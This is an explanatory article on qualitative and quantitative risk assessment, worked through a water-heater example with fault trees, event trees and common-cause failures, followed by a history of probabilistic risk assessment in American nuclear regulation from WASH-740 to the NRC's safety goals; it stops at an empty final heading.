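# Quantitative versus qualitative risk assessment for AI, with lessons from nuclear power and other high-risk industries

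## What makes a risk assessment qualitative or quantitative

Risk assessment means working out what could go wrong with an activity or technology, how likely that is and how much damage it would do, so that someone can decide whether to go ahead and with what precautions. An assessment is qualitative if its results are words, categories or arguments, and quantitative if they are probabilities. Semi-quantitative methods, which use scores or bands of numbers, lie in between. Engineers in nuclear power, spaceflight and other dangerous industries have taken the quantitative approach furthest, with a method called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). They list the ways a system can fail, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and add up the results, including their uncertainty. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the governments that oversee them,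 now have to choose among the same methods, and people in the field disagree about how far to trust the numbers.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981) gave the standard definition of risk in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a table in which each row lists a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and the damage *x* it would do. They defined risk as the whole table, R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}.

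A hazard is a source of danger, and harm is the injury or damage it may cause. Kaplan and Garrick's example of a hazard is the ocean. A passenger crossing it on the liner *Queen Elizabeth* runs a small risk of drowning, while a person crossing it in a rowboat runs a large one. Safeguards account for the difference, and they can reduce a risk but never eliminate it. Standards differ in how they define risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm, while ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad. For advanced AI, they give priority to Guide 51, whose definition is the one that matches Kaplan and Garrick's questions.

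Qualitative and quantitative risk assessments both have to describe in words what can go wrong, but they differ in how they express its likelihood. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) describes both as starting from failure scenarios. A qualitative assessment ends with a judgement of seriousness, often just an adjective, while a quantitative one ends with a failure probability or the probabilities of losses of different sizes.

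### Five ways to rate a water heater

A risk assessment of a household water heater, for example, can be qualitative, quantitative or somewhere in between. The hazard is water under pressure above a flame, and the harm is a burst tank that wrecks the house or hurts someone. The figures here and below are illustrative.

| Method | What the assessor reports about an explosion |
|---|---|
| Verbal rating | "Unlikely, but very serious" |
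| Risk matrix | Likelihood "rare", severity "major", so the cell is amber |
| Banded score | Likelihood 2 out of 5, where 2 means between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Single probability | 0.0003 a year, or 3 in 10,000 |
| Full probability distribution | The chance of each size of loss, with a range around each chance |

Two readers may take "unlikely" to mean quite different things, and no record of burst heaters could show that the word was wrong. Such a record could contradict a banded score, which stands for a range of probabilities. The range is still wide, so a heater with a 0.0002 chance of exploding gets the same score as one with a 0.0009 chance. A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood categories along one side and severity categories along the other. Its designer colours each cell in advance to show how urgently to act. The matrix is quick to use, but how well it ranks risks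 needs testing.

Paté-Cornell, who favours quantitative assessment, argues that qualitative ratings mix facts with the rater's preferences, give no rational basis for comparing risks, and generally leave out how one failure makes another more likely. She accepts that expert judgement in words is good enough when the right action is obvious, and that it is often unavoidable in an emergency, such as when a surgeon or pilot is in trouble. Her point about comparison seems right, since knowing only that two risks are both "unlikely" doesn't help anyone divide a budget between them. Her point about dependence is slightly overstated, because an engineer can show that one failure depends on another without putting a number on it, as in the diagrams described below.

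A full distribution needs more than one row in the table. Suppose the heater can fail in three ways.

| Scenario | Chance per year | Damage | Chance per year of at least this much damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak | 0.03 | $1,000 | 0.0333 |
| Split tank and flood | 0.003 | $10,000 | 0.0033 |
| Explosion | 0.0003 | $100,000 | 0.0003 |

The last column comes from adding the chances from the bottom row upwards. Plotted against damage, it makes a staircase.

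```
Chance per year of losing at least this much

0.0333 |──────────┐
       |          │
0.0033 |          └──────────┐
       |                     │
0.0003 |                     └──────────┐
       |                                │
       +──────────┴──────────┴──────────┴────
               $1,000     $10,000    $100,000
```

With more scenarios, the steps merge into a smooth line, which Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve and other analysts call an exceedance curve. The horizontal axis shows the size of a loss, and the curve's height shows how often losses of at least that size occur. The best-known examples appeared in the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American assessment of nuclear plants.

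Many engineers reduce the curve to one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, from an engineering textbook, gives the common formula, probability multiplied by consequences, and Siriwardana, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, teaches the same formula to NASA staff. Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading, and the heater example shows why. Each of the heater's three scenarios works out at $30 a year, so the formula rates a leak that costs $1,000 every thirty years or so the same as an explosion that destroys much of a house. An insurer with a million policies can treat the two as equal because it pays the average, but a family with one house can't.

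### Event trees and fault trees

In a PRA, the analyst would derive the explosion's 0.0003, which has so far been given without a source, from two kinds of diagram. The analyst works forwards from a cause in one and backwards from a result in the other.

The forward diagram is an event tree. It begins with an initiating event, such as a burner that keeps heating after the water is hot enough, which has a probability of 0.03 a year. The analyst then asks whether the relief valve opens. In 99 cases out of 100 it does, and hot water escapes without an explosion. In the remaining case the valve sticks and the tank bursts. The analyst might add a branch for whether anyone is in the room, with a probability of 0.1. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the probabilities along the path gives the probability of that scenario. An explosion with someone in the room therefore has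 a probability of 0.03 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00003 a year. Each factor must be the probability *given* what has already happened on that path, so 0.01 would be too low if overheating itself tends to jam the valve.

The backward diagram is a fault tree. Bell Labs devised the method in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme, and Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reproduces the simplified example that its engineers presented a year later, which was a household water heater. The analyst first names the event to explain, the "top event" F, a ruptured tank. Then comes the question of what would be immediately necessary and sufficient to cause it. The tank ruptures only if the burner fails to shut off *and* the relief valve fails to lift, so an AND gate joins these two. Call the relief valve's failure A. The burner fails to shut off if the temperature device fails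 to signal the controller (B), *or* the controller fails to work the gas valve (C), *or* the gas valve fails to close (D), so an OR gate joins those three. Writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition gives

F = A(B + C + D).

This multiplies out to AB + AC + AD. Each term is a minimal cut set, a smallest combination of failures that is enough to burst the tank. Without using any numbers, the analyst has learned that no single failure bursts the tank and that every combination that does includes the relief valve. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA's manual on the method, insist that a fault tree is a qualitative model, which an analyst may then quantify. The best-known quantitative tool therefore involves both kinds of assessment.

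To quantify the tree, we can assign the relief valve a 0.01 chance of sticking when high pressure should open it, and each of the other three parts a 0.01 chance of failing in a given year. Each cut set then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the three add up to 0.0003 a year. The exact figure is slightly lower, 0.000297, because addition double-counts the years in which two controls fail together. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider addition accurate as long as the individual probabilities stay below about 0.1.

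Assessors can also use the numbers to decide where to spend money. Halving the relief valve's failure rate halves the risk of an explosion, whereas halving the gas valve's failure rate cuts it by only a sixth. In large studies, too, a small share of the failures tends to account for most of the risk. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90 per cent of the top event's probability.

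In a full PRA, fault trees supply the probabilities at the branches of the event trees. Johnson's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, a practising analyst's account, lists the steps for a reactor: define the end states of interest, such as core damage; identify the initiating events, from a turbine trip to an earthquake; build the event trees and fault trees; and put in the numbers. For something as complicated as the Space Shuttle, the NASA handbook gives figures of tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees. Analysts usually break a system down only as far as components with known failure rates, such as a valve, because there is hardly any data on the valve's hundred-plus parts. A fault tree covers only the failures that the analysts judged realistic, and the calculation won't show whether they left one out.

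### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 assumes that the relief valve and the heating controls fail independently. Suppose instead that hard water leaves scale in the tank, and that in one year out of a thousand the scale both seizes the relief valve and coats the temperature sensor so thickly that the burner never shuts off. One cause has now defeated both protections. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and in the tree it needs a branch of its own:

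F = A(B + C + D) + S = 0.0003 + 0.001 = 0.0013.

The shared cause S is one-tenth as likely as the failure of any single part, but it makes up more than three-quarters of the total. It also makes a second relief valve less worth buying. A second valve, equally reliable and independent of the first, would cut the original 0.0003 to 0.000003. But if scale seizes both valves, the total falls only from 0.0013 to about 0.001.

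The effect of shared causes grows with the number of backups. Stamatelatos and colleagues take three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, in a system that fails only if all three do. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 1 in a billion. If 1 per cent of failures have a cause that disables all three, the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times higher. The handbook therefore tells analysts to distrust very small results, and calls probabilities of one in a billion or lower "fictitious", a sign that the fault tree is missing more likely ways for the system to fail. Wellock mentions a real case of a shared cause, at a West German reactor where a manufacturing defect disabled the relays of the scram system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency.

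The fraction of failures that share a cause is hard to know because such failures are rare. Siriwardana explains that NASA's analysts take their fractions from the American nuclear regulator's database because spaceflight has too little history. That is sensible, but it means the term most likely to dominate the risk estimate often has the least direct evidence.

### Chance variation and lack of knowledge

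The heater's risk involves two kinds of uncertainty. The first is chance variation, or aleatory uncertainty, which no amount of study removes. Even if the explosion rate were known to be 3 in 10,000 heaters a year, a country with a million heaters would average about 300 explosions a year, but the count in any particular year could easily be 280 or 320, and nobody could predict which houses would be affected. The second is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty. The true rate is unknown because the analyst has only a limited sample of old relief valves to go on, and the valve might stick one time in 100 or one time in 40. Testing more valves would reduce this uncertainty. Paté-Cornell explains the difference with a die. If the die is known to be fair, only the next throw is uncertain, but if it may be loaded, the chance of each face is uncertain as well.

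A fault tree that gives each event a single probability represents only randomness. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the same distinction between randomness, which the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) model itself represents, and epistemic uncertainty, which lies in how analysts formulated the model.

Analysts mostly use Monte Carlo sampling to carry uncertainty from lack of knowledge through to the result. They first replace each single number with a spread of possible values, often a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. An analyst can describe this distribution by a median and an "error factor". With a median of 0.01 and an error factor of 3, there is a 90 per cent chance that the true value lies between 0.0033 and 0.03. Analysts use a larger factor when the data are poorer. In Siriwardana's course, it runs from 3 for records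 of the same component on another launch vehicle to 15 for engineering judgement without a documented process.

A computer then draws one value at random from each spread. One draw might give 0.02 for A and 0.006, 0.011 and 0.009 for B, C and D, which makes F = 0.02 × 0.026 = 0.00052. The computer repeats this 10,000 times or more, and the results form the distribution of F. For the heater without its shared cause, and with an error factor of 3 on every part, the middle result is a little above 0.0003, and 90% of the results fall between about 0.0001 and 0.0012. If all four failure rates came from the same doubtful source, an error there would push them all in the same direction, so the analyst should draw one value and use it four times. That widens the 90% range to between 0.00003 and 0.0027.

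Kaplan and Garrick include this uncertainty in their definition of risk. They replace the single staircase with a family of curves, each with its own confidence level. The explosion step on the heater's 95 per cent curve is at 0.0012, so the analyst is 95 per cent confident that explosions are no more frequent than that.

However, sampling accounts only for the uncertainties that someone entered, so even a wide interval can fail to cover the risk from a missing scenario. The estimate that includes scale from hard water, 0.0013, is at or just above the top of the 0.0001 to 0.0012 range because the tree used to calculate that range had no branch for scale.

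### Accidents with no record

Many risks can be estimated by counting past accidents. Johnson notes that cars crash every day and statisticians can count the crashes, but severe reactor accidents are too rare for that. When an accident has never happened, the record gives little more than an upper limit on its rate. If accidents occur at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). At a rate of 0.003 a year, there is a 5 per cent chance of a thousand years without an accident. A thousand accident-free years therefore cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 350 a year, and they are also consistent with a rate of 1 in a million.

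Trees partly solve this problem, because pumps and valves fail often enough to count even where whole plants do not. To fill the remaining gaps, Paté-Cornell lists similar equipment elsewhere, laboratory tests, engineering models and, finally, experts. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists and combining them. The organisers define the quantity exactly, give every expert the same evidence, and ask each for a low, a middle and a high estimate with reasons. They may then weight the answers by each expert's credibility or bring the experts together to compare their evidence and assumptions, which Paté-Cornell thinks is often more useful. She warns that some experts do not know the limits of their own knowledge and that some skew their answers towards the decision they want. She advises asking each expert only about the part of the problem they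 really know.

The American nuclear regulator used the procedure to estimate how often large cooling pipes in reactors would break. According to a Federal Register notice (2005), the experts combined service history, computer studies of how cracks grow, and knowledge of how plants run. The final report, *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (Tregoning, Abramson and Scott, 2008), gives frequencies for breaks of different sizes.

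Such a panel supplies a degree of belief rather than a count. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a state of knowledge, and they define probability by comparison with a lottery. Suppose a basket holds coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. An expert who gives a pipe break a probability of 0.05 is as confident that it will happen as that a coupon drawn at random will be numbered 50 or lower. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, since probability is the tool for handling a shortage of data. How good the estimate is still depends on what the expert knows.

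Kaplan and Garrick apply the same reasoning to scenarios that nobody has thought of. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study had objected that any list of scenarios is incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a final row, "other", and estimating it with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a prior belief in the light of evidence. The evidence is that nothing in that row has happened yet, or it would have its own row. This evidence is stronger the longer people have been watching. By the formula above, a thousand years without such an event make rates much over 0.003 a year hard to believe. After only five years, rates up to about 0.6 a year are still plausible, so the estimate for "other" is little more than the analyst's prior belief.

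## How nuclear safety came to rest on accident probabilities

By 1950 the committee of scientists that reviewed the safety of American reactors had begun to worry about those at Hanford, Washington, which made plutonium for nuclear weapons. The committee had learned of new ways a reactor might run out of control and explode. According to Wellock, the NRC's historian, proof that the odds of a disaster were one in a million would have settled the members' concerns, but nobody could supply it. The first study to calculate such odds for a whole power plant came out in 1975, and American regulators did not endorse the method as general policy until 1995.

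### Safety by rules and judgement

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States. Its safety rules contained no probabilities. The staff listed accidents that they thought could credibly happen, known as design-basis accidents, such as the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe. Designers had to show that a plant would withstand each of them under conservative assumptions, for instance that the power supply and the most important pump both failed during the emergency. The AEC also wanted defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection, from emergency cooling to a thick containment building around the reactor.

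Calling an accident "credible" implied a rough judgement of its probability. Bartel (2016), in the NRC-published history *WASH-1400*, explains that the AEC counted a loss of outside electricity as credible and a meteor strike as possible but not credible. Engineers based such judgements on experience and did not quantify them.

Where experience ran out, the AEC's advisers fell back on distance. The physicist Edward Teller, who led the committee that worried about Hanford, proposed with his colleagues that nobody should live within R miles of a reactor, where

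R = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts).

Under the formula, a 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford needed five empty miles on every side. The required zones around Hanford's reactors extended past the edge of the site, which was already one of the emptiest the government had. A reactor with twelve times the power, a normal size by the 1970s, would have needed 17 miles. The committee defended the formula because so little was known, but the government was not going to stop making plutonium, so it needed some other assurance of safety.

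General Electric (GE), which ran Hanford for the government, tried to calculate the probability of a disaster there. In 1953 its head of statistics at the site wrote a memo proposing that analysts treat a disaster as the end of a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimate the probability of each link, and combine them. This is the reasoning behind an event tree. GE gave up after eight months because its staff could not think of all the paths to failure and their failure records did not suit the calculation. Bartel adds that the statisticians did not know reactors and the engineers did not know statistics.

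### WASH-740 and its unpublished update

The damage from an accident was easier to estimate than its probability. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated the damage for Congress, which was drafting a law to indemnify the nuclear industry. In the report, WASH-740, Brookhaven's scientists assumed that a reactor suddenly lost its cooling water and that the emergency cooling and the containment both failed. They calculated that the accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage.

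The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) asked experts how likely a major reactor accident was. It reported a chance of around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give a number because they thought any number would suggest that the probability could be estimated. WASH-740 therefore gave a specific death toll with a probability in which even the AEC had little confidence, and opponents of nuclear power quoted the death toll for years.

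In 1964 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, asked for an update. One of its members expected newer safety systems to improve the result. Frank Pittman, the AEC's head of reactor research, had warned that it would get worse, because reactors were now larger and held more radioactive material. The new worst case was indeed higher, at about 45,000 deaths.

The AEC then looked for accident probabilities to put this figure in context, and got two estimates. A contractor, Planning Research Corporation, used the short operating record to put the chance of a major accident at 1 in 500 or less per year of reactor operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of the plant's systems, gave a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. (Bartel credits the contractor with the second range, but Wellock, who cites the contractor's report,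 treats the two estimates as separate.) A fleet of 1,000 reactors could have two major accidents a year at 1 in 500, while at 10⁻¹⁶ a single reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one.

The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of 20 trillion. Part of the gap is only apparent, because the contractor's 1 in 500 is an upper bound, the lowest that a short record could support, and the true rate could have been far lower. The second estimate is harder to justify. Bartel reports that the AEC blamed the errors on the difficulty of estimating common-cause failures. The agency left the whole update unpublished and went back to defending its qualitative approach.

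### The 1966 containment debate

Until 1966 the AEC had a good reply to WASH-740. It argued that the containment building would hold whatever escaped from the reactor, so even the worst accident would do no harm outside and its probability hardly mattered. That year, experts reviewing plans for large new reactors at Dresden in Illinois and Indian Point in New York realised that if cooling failed in a reactor of that size, the core might melt through its steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after a joke that the core would keep melting all the way to China.

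Some members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had succeeded Teller's committee, wanted stronger containments and several different kinds of protection. GE wanted to make the emergency cooling so redundant that the core would never melt, and to judge safety by the probability of a meltdown. The GE executive Robert Richards called the AEC's belief in containment "almost mystical". GE also complained, correctly as it turned out, that the design-basis accidents left out small mishaps that could grow into serious ones. Clifford Beck, an adviser to the AEC's regulators, answered that GE had missed the value of independent defences that differ in kind. His point was sound, because identical backups can fail from the same cause, as when scale seizes both relief valves on a water heater.

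The AEC refused to relax its containment requirements in exchange for better cooling. But its own task force, led by William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, endorsed making emergency cooling so reliable that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and the AEC moved its research from molten cores to cooling tests. Its design criteria shifted in the same direction. A 1965 draft contained about two dozen criteria, one of which required the containment to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling. The 1967 draft contained 70, with many more requirements for backup equipment, and required only that the containment have a "substantial margin" in such a failure.

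Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, thought this debate had profound consequences. The AEC could no longer argue that a severe accident would be harmless, so it had to argue that one was extremely unlikely. Reactor safety had become, in Weinberg's word, "probabilistic", but nobody had a reliable estimate of the probability at the time. This was the technical reason regulators came to need such estimates, and it would have applied even without public opposition to nuclear plants.

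### Farmer, Starr and the reactors that might not shut down

In 1967, F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, proposed a way for regulators to use accident probabilities if someone could supply them. He objected to judging plants by design-basis accidents because the choice of accidents seemed arbitrary. He instead proposed a limit line on a graph, with the size of a radioactive release on one axis (measured in iodine-131, which the thyroid can absorb) and its frequency on the other. A plant would be acceptable if all its possible accidents fell on the safe side of the line. A line that weighted large and small accidents equally would allow a release ten times larger to happen a tenth as often. Farmer believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the line to require large releases to be rarer than that.

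Two years later Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, extended the idea to every technology. He used records of accidents, disease and insurance to work out how much risk people already accepted for a given benefit, and concluded that nuclear power was safer than almost anything else. Starr thought regulators could answer "How safe is safe enough?" in the same way. Researchers later found the question harder than he had supposed, partly because much of the public did not trust the experts who would do the calculations.

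Engineers discovered that the numbers were still far from usable when they argued over failed emergency shutdowns. In 1969 E. P. Epler, a consultant to the advisory committee, pointed out that every plant had a mishap about once a year that required the reactor to shut down automatically. One such mishap was a loss of feedwater, the water that carries heat away from the reactor system. Epler estimated that the shutdown system would fail about once in every thousand times it was needed, because a fire or a manufacturing defect could disable all its duplicate parts together. At that rate, the country could expect about one failed shutdown a year once it had 1,000 reactors.

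GE gave the probability as 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, less than one in 400 trillion. The AEC staff put the unreliability of the shutdown system near one in 1,000, and other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated it at between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities". According to NASA's fault-tree handbook, a result as low as one in a billion should make analysts suspect that they have missed likelier ways for a system to fail. GE's figure was far lower, and Epler had already named two such ways, a fire and a manufacturing defect.

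During this dispute the AEC's staff wrote down a numerical safety goal for the first time, though only informally. The chance of a major accident should be at most 10⁻⁶ a year, and any one scenario should contribute at most a tenth of that, or 10⁻⁷. Nobody could have checked the second figure from experience, because 95 per cent confidence in it would require about 30 million reactor-years without a failure, by the formula for accident-free records in the previous section. That is 30,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 reactors. The advisory committee's consultants urged the AEC to learn to build its own fault trees. The question of failed shutdowns stayed open for another 15 years.

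### Why the AEC commissioned a study

These arguments had not persuaded the AEC to try a full calculation. Hanauer doubted that analysts could list every way a reactor might fail or that they had enough data on failure rates. Only political pressure overcame his objections.

In 1970, Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who had already criticised the AEC for testing nuclear weapons in his state, asked to see the 1965 update of WASH-740. The AEC refused, but it had to offer a senator something, so it promised him a new study. It planned to spend about $200,000 and use a few staff, but they were too busy with licence applications to make any progress.

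A new environmental law added to the pressure by requiring the AEC, from 1970, to report on the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. The AEC left out the most severe accidents, which it called Class 9, on the grounds that their probability was 10⁻⁸. The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted more than the AEC's assertion. In 1971 a federal appeals court issued a harshly worded ruling in the Calvert Cliffs case that the AEC had to consider a wider range of hazards. The AEC stopped licensing plants for 18 months while it changed its procedures. President Nixon then appointed commissioners from outside the nuclear field, among them the economist James Schlesinger and the biologist Dixy Lee Ray, who were more willing to try new methods. The Joint Committee in Congress feared losing control of nuclear policy, and in October 1971 it asked for a study too.

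Most of the AEC's leaders expected good news from the study. R. E. Hollingsworth, the general manager, thought it would "bury WASH-740", and Schlesinger hoped it would show that existing designs were far more conservative than necessary. Commissioner James Ramey remembered how the 1965 probabilities had turned out and was much less keen. He joked that he was against the study if it showed even one death, and he wanted convincing probabilities before anyone calculated death tolls.

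By the spring of 1973, Ramey had few alternatives left to a full study. Myron Cherry, a lawyer for antinuclear groups, was threatening to sue for the 1965 update, and the AEC concluded that it would have to release the document, including the estimate of 45,000 deaths. The EPA was preparing its own study of risk, with a version of Farmer's curve as a proposed standard. In May, Norman Rasmussen, the professor the AEC had hired to lead the new study, gave the commissioners a rough estimate that a meltdown with serious effects on health was a one-in-a-million event, though he had done little of the fault-tree work by then. Ramey gave way, and the full study went ahead.

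### The Reactor Safety Study

Rasmussen taught nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked on the study part-time, while Saul Levine of the AEC ran it day to day. Rasmussen had warned Hanauer at their first meeting that the results would lack precision, and Hanauer had accepted that the team might have to "learn by trying". The final report, the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400, puts the effort at 60 people, 70 person-years and about $4 million over three years. The cost was twenty times the budget of the study first promised to Gravel.

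The team analysed two plants, one for each of the main American designs. They used event trees to trace thousands of paths from mishaps such as a leak or a loss of outside power, and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. Engineers had used both kinds of tree before, and the study's main innovation was joining them into one calculation. The team drew on records for pumps, pipes and valves, and on estimates of mistakes by operators and maintenance crews. For paths that ended in a melted core, they estimated how much radioactivity would escape and combined the releases with weather records and census data. This gave 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population.

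Engineers had long said that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The August 1974 draft of WASH-1400 gave a probability of about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, roughly sixty times higher, and the final report gave 1 in 20,000. The estimated harm, however, was much lower than in WASH-740.

| Accident | Chance per reactor per year | Chance per year with 100 reactors |
|---|---|---|
| Any core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
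| 10 or more early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| 100 or more early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 or more early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

By these figures, only about one meltdown in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards. The most likely meltdown would kill nobody and do less than $1 million of damage beyond the plant. The worst case the team calculated was 3,300 early deaths, with a probability of about one in a billion.

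The causes, like the probability, were unexpected. The rupture of the largest pipe, the accident that had shaped much of the AEC's rulebook, contributed little to the risk. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of it. The team also identified a loss of all electrical power as an important route to a meltdown. Engineers had not ranked these causes highest using judgement alone, although in 1966 GE had suspected that small mishaps were important.

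The executive summary was much less careful than the analysis behind it. It grew out of a section that Ramey had added to put nuclear power in a good light, and it compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risk of a meteor striking a populated area. In 1974 Ray had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as being dealt four of a kind at poker twice. Poker odds are exact, but the team thought its accident probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The charts comparing reactors with air crashes and earthquakes also counted only early deaths. Elsewhere, the study predicted that an accident with a one-in-a-million chance would cause about 170 extra cancers a year for several decades, or thousands in all.

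### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a committee of the House of Representatives, held hearings on the study. He told the NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. Udall wanted a new summary, but the NRC instead asked seven experts to review the whole study. The group, led by Hal Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, reported in September 1978.

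The reviewers credited Rasmussen's team with making the study of reactor safety more rational and with showing how to estimate risk wherever there were enough data on failures. But the team had covered only two reactors, and only while they ran at full power. The reviewers also doubted the team's weather model, thought its evacuation plans too optimistic, and wanted better treatment of earthquakes, fires and human error. The omission of fires was awkward because in 1975 a worker looking for air leaks with a candle had set fire to control cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The fire burned for seven hours and made equipment throughout the plant switch on and off at random, a clear case of common-cause failure.

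The most damaging criticism concerned uncertainty. Robert Budnitz, one of the seven, later recalled that the team had tried to estimate its uncertainties but understated them "by a good deal". Lewis told the commissioners that the uncertainties were so large that he could learn nothing useful from the study about the safety of civilian reactors as a whole.

In January 1979, a little over three years after the study was published, the NRC withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and declared the peer review inadequate. It also warned against using absolute values of risk uncritically. The commissioners still thought the main report contained important insights, but newspapers reported that the agency had disowned the study.

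Two months later, on 28 March, maintenance workers at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania accidentally stopped the feedwater pumps. The reactor shut down as it should. Then a relief valve stuck open and cooling water began to escape. An indicator in the control room made the valve appear closed, so the operators did not realise they had a leak, and they cut back the emergency cooling. Part of the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received no significant dose of radiation.

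The accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as important and that the AEC had largely left out of its design-basis accidents. The study's reputation recovered quickly, and deservedly so for its findings on causes, even though the team had not modelled a plant of that design. The accident was weaker support for the study's probabilities. American reactors of the types in the study had run for a total of about 200 years by 1975, and perhaps 450 by the time of the accident. If the chance of a meltdown was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of one in 450 years of operation was only about 2 per cent. Either the country had been unlucky or the estimate was too low, and one accident was not enough to show which. The worldwide record, which now includes the 2011 accident at Fukushima, is a better test.

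### How the NRC adopted the method

Levine, by now the NRC's head of research, had already begun work on the gaps the reviewers had found, and the accident at Three Mile Island made the work urgent. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory developed a way to include earthquakes in the risk assessments, and Sandia National Laboratories studied fires and human error. A German team applied similar techniques to the Biblis plant and got similar results.

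Analysts also began to study one plant at a time. In a 1989 paper for the American Nuclear Society (ANS), John Garrick, who with Kaplan had defined risk as a table of scenarios, described what he had learned from more than 20 such studies. Large pipe breaks were again a minor contributor, and most containments were much stronger than their designs required. Supporting equipment, such as the ventilation in machinery rooms, mattered far more than engineers had thought. The location of a backup was often more important than the number of backups, presumably because one fire, flood or broken fan can disable two pumps in the same room. Garrick warned against a "numbers game" and valued the calculation mainly because it made analysts find out what drove the risk at a particular plant. An engineer could act on most of his examples without knowing the plant's total risk.

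In 1986, seven years after Three Mile Island, the NRC answered Starr's question with a set of safety goals. Under these goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of accidental death for people living within a mile, or to the risk of death from cancer for people living within ten miles. The goals guide the NRC's decisions but are not legal limits. Calculating health effects for every plant is laborious, so the NRC came to rely on a simpler benchmark, a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) a year.

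Rough arithmetic connects the benchmark to the first goal. The Reactor Safety Study put an American's chance of dying in any kind of accident at 1 in 1,600 a year, and 0.1 per cent of that is 1 in 1.6 million. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the plant meets the goal as long as the accident has less than a 1 in 160 chance of killing any particular neighbour. Containment and evacuation have to keep the chance that low, so the NRC also uses a second measure, the large early release frequency, which covers accidents in which a lot of radioactivity escapes before people nearby can leave.

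The benchmark was not demanding by the standards of the time. It was twice the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated, and the NRC wanted goals that existing plants could achieve. Most plants met it when analysts counted only failures that began inside the plant, but it was less clear whether they met it once earthquakes, floods and storms were included. The NRC kept the old figure of one in a million in a further goal, for a large release of radioactivity from any one plant.

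Individual rules followed slowly. The NRC took until 1988 to require plants to cope with a total loss of electrical power, 13 years after the Reactor Safety Study had identified the danger. In 1990 it published NUREG-1150, a successor study that drew on panels of experts. In 1995 it issued a policy statement endorsing the use of PRA throughout its work, and in 1998 it published Regulatory Guide 1.174, a guide to combining risk estimates with other safety requirements.

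PRA is now part of the daily running of American plants. Operators use it to decide how long a piece of safety equipment may stay out of service, and they update the calculation as conditions in the plant change (Miller, Hess and Smith, 2020, *R&D Roadmap to Enhance Industry Legacy Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods and Tools*). NRC staff use it to judge how serious an incident was. Miller and colleagues cite an industry study in which the average estimated core damage frequency fell by a factor of ten over 30 years, while plants' output rose from about 70 per cent of the maximum to over 90 per cent. The frequencies come from the plants' own models, so some of the fall may reflect changes in the models. The models have also become hard to use. A model that covers fires can take several days to run, and non-specialist operators and managers struggle to understand the results.

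The older rules mostly stayed in place. In the early 2000s the industry asked the NRC to stop treating the rupture of the largest pipe as a design-basis accident, since pipes a metre wide with walls ten centimetres thick do not suddenly break in two. The expert panel on pipe breaks described in the previous section was part of this effort. Concerns about defence in depth, and later the Fukushima accident, delayed the change. The NRC eventually dropped the proposal when its budget shrank.

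### The rules in 2026

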